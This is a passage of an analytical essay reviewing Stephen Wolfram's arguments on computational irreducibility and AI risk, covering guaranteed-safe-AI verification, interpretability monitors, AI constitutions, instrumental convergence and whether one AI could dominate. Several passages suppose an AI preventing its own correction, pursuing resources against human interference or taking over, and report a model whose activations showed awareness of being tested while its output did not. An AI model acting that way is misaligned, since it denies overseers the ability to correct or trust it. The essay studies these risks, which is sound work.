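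The proof concerns exact actions, and Yampolskiy grants that outcomes are often easier to predict. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know what move it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining as evidence that people can predict large-scale behaviour without the details. He still concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility" forever. That conclusion needs a further argument, because people can sometimes rule out an action without being able to predict the exact one. For example, if a chess program picks its moves from a list of legal ones, a beginner can be sure it will never make an illegal move without knowing which move comes next.

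"Guaranteed safe AI" is a research programme that tries to extend this kind of certainty to more important properties. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so nobody needs to understand how the AI produced it.

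Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification over n steps of the model. It then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 99 per cent over ten steps but only 37 per cent over a thousand. The guarantee weakens over longer periods, which is one reason they suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again.

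They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world that can be modelled accurately. This is a good answer to anyone who holds both that the world is irreducible and that AI could take it over. It is less reassuring about whether humans can verify that an AI is safe. The AI needs to find only one plan that works, and can choose one with predictable steps, while a verifier has to rule out harm from everything the AI might do. Humans may also be unable to check the model the AI uses to plan.

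Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree with Wolfram about specification. They call "harm" a vague predicate and note that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking it once an AI optimises against that measure. Their nearer-term examples are therefore narrow, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

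Others have taken up parts of the programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, and notes that guarantees may cover only some modules of a system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn from experience a world model that a verifier can analyse. This is a research proposal, not yet a working general system.

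Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that Rice's theorem rules out a general test for arbitrary AI models. They answer that developers can build an AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so that its alignment follows from its construction. They also want every AI to be guaranteed to halt after finitely many steps. Proving the operations aligned, however, brings back the problem of specification.

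A time limit is enough to make a program halt, as in the bounded-output example, but the program can still do a lot of damage before it stops. If a program always stops within a fixed time and its inputs have a limited length, anyone could in principle answer every question about its outputs by trying all the inputs. A language model has far too many inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of length 1,000. For real systems, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability, and a useful proof has to use some structure in the program instead of trying every case.

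### How deeply AI systems compute

Wolfram's argument starts from the claim that a capable AI computes irreducibly. Yet in the same 2023 essay, he describes ChatGPT's neural network as too shallow for that. To produce the next word or piece of a word, the network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. A single pass can't return to its own results, which a Turing machine can do without limit. Wolfram writes that without this recirculation, the computation can't show irreducibility.

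However, a language model adds each new word to the text and takes the longer text as input to produce the next one, so the text can serve as working memory. Wolfram suspected that ChatGPT, or a larger version of it, could carry out any computation this way, for example by writing out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape. He thought that in practice it almost always did something much shallower.

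Since then, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 words of working makes at least 10,000 passes in sequence, and each can use the results of earlier ones. Tools remove the limit more directly, because a model that can write and run programs can use a universal system, however shallow its own network is. Wolfram had already noted that ChatGPT could often avoid mistakes in deeper computations by calling Wolfram|Alpha.

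The premise therefore fits the AI agents of 2026 much better than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023. But tools also make some guarantees possible. An agent's request to send a payment or delete a file passes through ordinary software, which can enforce a limit as the last step of the bounded-output program does.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram argued for the premise differently, by training very simple systems that he calls rule arrays. A rule array resembles the history of a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. The goal was for a pattern grown from one black cell to survive for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram trained the arrays by repeatedly switching the rule at one randomly chosen place and keeping the change if it did not make the result worse. This easily reached the goal. A person could also reach it by placing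 a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, but training usually found a far more complicated solution that happened to work.

Wolfram infers that machine learning picks out pieces of irreducible computation that suit the purpose, and seldom builds a mechanism that people could explain. He therefore sees a trade-off between a system whose behaviour people can broadly guarantee and one that makes the richest use of computation. In the 2026 essay he compares trained networks to trained wild animals, because a piece of irreducible computation may always cause unexpected behaviour.

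The experiment shows that training can find complicated solutions where simple ones exist, but not that those solutions are irreducible. Wolfram infers that from how they look. His inference is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 remark about ChatGPT. Data passes through a rule array only once too, so by the standard he used then, a rule array would be too shallow for irreducibility.

### What people can read from a trained network

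Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have tested the claim about mechanisms on much larger systems, with mixed findings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a network with later design improvements but the same size and training data.

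If this holds up, Wolfram was wrong to expect no understandable mechanism, but understanding the mechanism would not make networks predictable. In rule 30, the behaviour of each cell fits in one line and is fully understood, yet nobody can predict the centre column.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Wolfram might take these decisions as support for his view, but they are weak evidence of irreducibility. A full understanding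 may simply be slow and expensive to reach, and Lindsey's stated reasons are largely about the urgency of present-day safety problems.

One such problem is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. To learn how it reached an answer, people increasingly have to look at its activations, the numbers passing between its layers.

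Researchers can already read some of what these activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested while its written output gave no sign of it. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, they checked these findings by other means. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on another tool, which identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

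In Wolfram's terms, these readable features are pockets of reducibility that matter for safety. A monitor that reads them can detect harmful behaviour as it happens, even if nobody foresaw it. Such monitoring does not guarantee how a model will behave. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors as increasingly urgent.

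## What Wolfram concludes about AI risk and governance

Even if nobody can guarantee what a capable AI will do, people still have to decide what to ask of it and how to live alongside it. Wolfram argues, mainly in the 2023 essay, that people must choose principles for AIs without expecting any theory to supply the right ones, and that they will live with AIs much as they live with nature. He also argues that no single AI can dominate the others permanently.

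### Choosing principles

AI alignment is the effort to make AI act in line with human intentions and values. A mathematical definition of alignment would need a standard for the AI's behaviour to match, and Wolfram denies that theory can supply one. He writes that many sets of ethical principles are possible, and that which of them AIs should follow is "basically just a choice".

He considers some ways of avoiding the choice. AIs could imitate what people do, but people do many bad things. They could follow what people aspire to, but cultures have different aspirations and share few principles, if any. An AI told to make everything as good as possible would still face trade-offs. One decision might be very good for 99 per cent of people and very bad for the rest, while another is fairly good for 60 per cent and fairly bad for 40.

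Wolfram also said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, that a scientist can study one part of a system and ignore everything else, but that nobody can do this in ethics. This is too strong, because people make reasonable ethical decisions without tracing every consequence. Breaking a car window is wrong, for example, but it becomes right if a child is trapped inside on a hot day, and people follow such changes easily. They can recognise good behaviour in most cases, and give an AI examples of it, without having a formula for it. Wolfram's remaining objection, that nobody can predict how an AI will extrapolate from examples, is about prediction rather than ethics.

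AI might also help people make collective decisions. Instead of picking from a few options on a ballot, each voter could write an essay about how they want the world to be, and an AI could consult all the essays whenever a decision came up. Wolfram called this "promptocracy" in a 2024 interview with Katherine Mangu-Ward of *Reason* magazine, "Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI". He doesn't think AI offers a fundamentally new solution to collective decisions, because somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

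### A constitution with no room for patches

Wolfram calls an agreed set of principles for AIs an AI constitution, an idea he also put forward in 2016. In the 2023 version, people would write most of the constitution in a precise computational language, ideally his company's Wolfram Language. Where definitions are fuzzy, neural networks would interpolate from examples. Different groups might adopt different constitutions, and on top of them a huge network of self-executing contracts would more or less run the world.

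The constitution would also have to settle whether AIs have rights and who is responsible for what they do. Wolfram imagines a bot that no longer has an identifiable owner, befriends people on social media and pays its running costs from donations. Even if the bot feels no pain, deleting it would hurt the people who befriended it. If it starts doing bad things, people will need some form of "bot justice".

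Wolfram compares ethical principles to the axioms of mathematics and applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to them. He argues that no general procedure can tell whether a set of principles is consistent or whether it answers every ethical question, and that adding principles never fills all the gaps. The comparison is loose, because an AI constitution has to guide actions rather than prove theorems. It can include a default rule that the AI must leave things as they are and ask a person if it can't derive an answer from its principles within a minute. Every case then has an answer, though it may be a bad one for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorem, such as harm caused by the delay.

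His more practical worry is that a constitution AIs follow strictly couldn't be patched, as human legal systems are when new situations come up. An AI, he argues, has no way to "see that it's a bug" when the rules produce results people dislike. The constitution could evolve automatically in response to events, but nobody could predict whether it would evolve in the right direction.

A constitution can be revised, and OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec, a public description in ordinary language of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. OpenAI can still patch the document, but relying on judgment brings back the problem of extrapolation, since nobody has checked in advance what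 a model will judge best in an unforeseen case. Revision also works only while people notice failures and can retrain or stop the model. If an AI could prevent its own correction, people would be in the situation Wolfram describes, however often they had revised the document before.

### Living with AIs as with nature

Wolfram compares the civilisation he expects AIs to form with nature. People already live with weather they can only partly predict. He thinks they will be able to say some things about AIs too, perhaps in terms closer to psychology than to physics. He also expects surprises, possibly including "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". He thinks the best that people can do is build their civilisation so that such events don't fundamentally matter to it.

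Wolfram has long been comfortable with this prospect. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) mentions that he is used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter than he is too.

Wolfram points out one weakness in the comparison between AIs and nature. People and their ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years, and their senses and minds exploit pockets of reducibility in it. They have no such preparation for AIs, so at first AIs may be much less predictable than the weather. New science may help, but he thinks how people arrange their lives around AIs may matter more.

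A bigger weakness is that weather has no goals. Engineers can use records of past storms to work out how high a sea wall must be, because a storm doesn't look for the lowest point in the wall. An AI pursuing a goal that the wall obstructs might do that, and the records would then be a poor guide. People can also choose not to build an AI, or switch it off, which they can't do with a hurricane.

They can also limit what an AI does, but Wolfram expects this to make it much less useful. He told Mangu-Ward that AIs will suggest all kinds of actions, and many people will simply follow the suggestions, as they follow a GPS. Some of the results will be unwanted. The alternative is to restrict the AI until it does only what people want and can predict, but then "it can't do very much".

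The trade-off is less severe when people restrict an AI's access instead of its thinking. A company could let an AI read its accounts but not make payments. The AI could then analyse the accounts in ways nobody foresaw, and the company would lose only the convenience of automatic payments. As Wolfram's remark about GPS shows, though, the restriction achieves little if an employee makes every payment the AI recommends.

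### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An AI's goals also make some things about it easier to predict. In Yampolskiy's example, Deep Blue's developers knew that it would try to win but not which moves it would make. The result of a game can also be predictable. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its tenth move, but can be almost certain of losing.

The program chooses moves that lead toward a win. If the beginner plays something unexpected, the program changes its reply and still heads for a win, so a great many sequences of moves end in the same result. An observer can predict that result knowing only the program's goal and how much stronger it is than its opponent, but would have to play as well as the program to predict the exact sequence.

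The Elo system for rating chess players expresses this as a formula. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses no information about moves. In Wolfram's terms, the result is a pocket of reducibility, which exists because the program pursues a goal.

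Wolfram disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky objects even to the phrase "AI risk" because, as MIRI (2025) quotes him, nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. The two talked for more than four hours in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to MLST's summary, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that AIs may develop goals that diverge from human values, while Wolfram questioned whether they would necessarily develop such goal-directed behaviour.

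A listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, suggests that the two men came closer to agreeing on where bad goals might originate. Wolfram considered how quirks of training could give an AI at least one unintended goal. His intuition seemed to be that an arbitrary goal would not, on average, be lethal to people. He compared the possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment.

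The listener finds instrumental convergence more convincing. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so an AI might seek both, whatever its ultimate goal. Like the chess prediction, this describes where an AI's actions tend to lead without specifying the actions. But the listener admits it's unclear why almost every goal would make an AI pursue resources and freedom from interference hard enough to endanger everyone. A commenter on the account suspected that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are computationally irreducible. That seems right, because the argument depends on AIs' goals and capabilities, and an irreducible AI could be harmless or lethal.

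Unpredictability alone therefore justifies neither reassurance nor alarm. People who can't foresee how an AI would defeat them may still have good reason to expect that it would. But the chess beginner's certainty of losing doesn't carry over to them, because the rules of chess make the two players' goals incompatible and no such rule applies to people and AIs. The chess forecast also rests on the results of many earlier games, and people have no comparable record for an AI far more capable than any before it.

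### The argument against an apex intelligence

Wolfram finds irreducibility reassuring in one respect. He argues that no computational system can be best at everything, so an AI could not improve itself into the single, dominant "apex intelligence" that some people fear. For any specified achievement, some other system exceeds it. He attributes this result to metabiology, a young field that studies evolution through the mathematics of programs. His example is that, whatever running time anyone names, some Turing machine runs for longer and then halts. He concludes that there will inevitably be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner.

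The example is correct but assumes that machines can be any size. There are only finitely many Turing machines with five states and two symbols, so among those that halt from a blank tape, at least one runs longest. Only a machine with more states or symbols can run longer before halting. The number of chips on Earth is also finite, so the best AI that anyone can build may well have no superior.

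The theorem also shows only that a better program exists among all possible programs. Somebody still has to find, build and run it, and a dominant AI might prevent that. An AI also doesn't need to be best at everything to dominate people. It would be enough to outdo them at what their position depends on, such as science, persuasion, business and war. Humans drove many species to extinction while remaining worse than some of them at running, smelling and flying.

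Wolfram partly accepts this. He writes that an ecosystem may be the inevitable final outcome but not what happens in the shorter term, and that the current tendency to centralise AI carries "a certain danger". AIs may also pick up a "drive to win" from humans, who were shaped by a long evolutionary struggle, and direct it against people. He suggests that an AI constitution could break this connection until the AIs reach an equilibrium on their own. The ecosystem argument is therefore least reassuring about the near term.

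### Contests between small programs

Wolfram has since studied competition directly, in *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026), by making very simple programs play each other repeatedly. In the main game, each of two players chooses one of two actions. If the actions match, the first player gains a point and the second loses one; if they differ, the reverse happens. Most of the players are finite state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine's state determines its next action, and its opponent's last action determines which state it moves to.

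There are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. Wolfram played each machine against all the others of its size, and larger machines against smaller ones. The table shows the average score per round against all 22 two-state machines, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Machine | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | 0.15 |
| Best three-state machine | 0.59 |
| A ten-state machine found by simulated evolution | 1.00 |

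Wolfram found the ten-state machine by making random changes to a machine and keeping those that didn't lower its score. In the long run it beats every two-state machine, because it is large enough to use different parts against different opponents. It also averages 0.60 against the 956 three-state machines, which it had not evolved to beat.

The no-apex argument holds in this game, since for every machine, another with no more states beats it in every round. The rival contains a copy of the first machine's rules. Because the first machine responds only to the rival's actions, the rival can track its state and always give the winning reply. But this doesn't help the two-state machines, which are too small to contain a copy of the ten-state machine and still lose to it.

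Being larger doesn't guarantee a win in every contest. In the matching game, a player who tosses a fair coin each round breaks even on average against any opponent. Wolfram's machines can't do this because they are deterministic. In most real conflicts, random behaviour doesn't offer this protection.

Which machine counts as best also depends on the measure and the game. Among three-state machines, one has the highest mean score and a different one has the highest median. Wolfram also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, became famous for winning a tournament of submitted programs, but it ranks quite far down among all two-state machines. The top-ranked two-state machine cooperates until its opponent betrays it, then betrays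 forever.

Wolfram concludes that there is basically no way to learn how such contests turn out except to run them, and that it will be hard to prove in advance which strategy is best. In one contest between two cellular automata, each behaves simply on its own, but together they produce a complicated sequence with no sign of repetition, and after 500 rounds it still isn't clear which will win. Finite state machines are a poor example because their games soon repeat. A ten-state and a two-state machine have only 20 combined states, so their game must start repeating within 20 rounds, and those rounds determine the result of an endless contest.

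However, winning doesn't require complicated behaviour. Wolfram Science's *Games between programs*, a note in *A New Kind of Science*, observed that the automata that win most often seem to win in rather simple ways. The 2026 essay finds the same for cellular automata, but finds no strong connection between complexity and success among three-state machines. A dominant AI might likewise win by a method that people could understand, though they might still be unable to stop it.

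### Setting AIs against each other

If no AI can be both capable and guaranteed safe, several competing AIs might still keep one another in check. Wolfram told Mangu-Ward that a society of AIs is more stable than "the one AI that rules them all". Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues develop this idea into a proposal in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that full alignment is impossible for any AI general enough to be a universal system. This argument has the same gap as the one from Rice's theorem, since a limit on judging all systems doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. But their proposal doesn't depend on alignment being impossible, because a diversity of AIs could be useful even if alignment were difficult but possible.

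They recommend cultivating many AIs with different, partly conflicting goals, so that those friendlier to humans can counteract the others. Their main quantitative claim is that if the AIs are independent, the probability of all of them becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. For example, if each of ten independent AIs has a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion.

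If ten AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and it rises as more AIs are added. The proposal therefore depends on whether the other AIs can stop a harmful one in time. They may be able to when defence is about as easy as attack. But if a single AI could release a deadly pathogen before the others reacted, having more AIs would increase the risk.

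The models' independence is also doubtful, since developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all the models share a dangerous flaw, the chance that they all fail together can't fall below 1 per cent, however many there are.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their ideas in debates between language models. One group had commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person who tried to provoke them. The other had models that anyone can download and modify. Two of these had instructions to be disruptive. One argued aggressively against human-centred values, and the other proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI. The topics included euthanasia, free speech and how to end the exploitation of the Earth's resources, even if that required radical changes to civilisation.

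To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a stability score. Forty per cent of the score reflected how close the comment's meaning was to the recent conversation, and the rest reflected changes in complexity and emotional tone. When a model's score dropped below a threshold, they checked whether a disruptive participant had recently made a similar comment. The commercial models mostly stayed cautious, and the person in their debates made most of the risky comments. The open models expressed a wider range of views and were easier for the disruptive models to influence.

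The score is an indirect measure, since a model can change its tone without changing its position. What models write in a debate is also weak evidence of whether AIs with real power would restrain one another. Some models changed position easily, which could help friendly AIs persuade hostile ones but could also leave them open to persuasion themselves.
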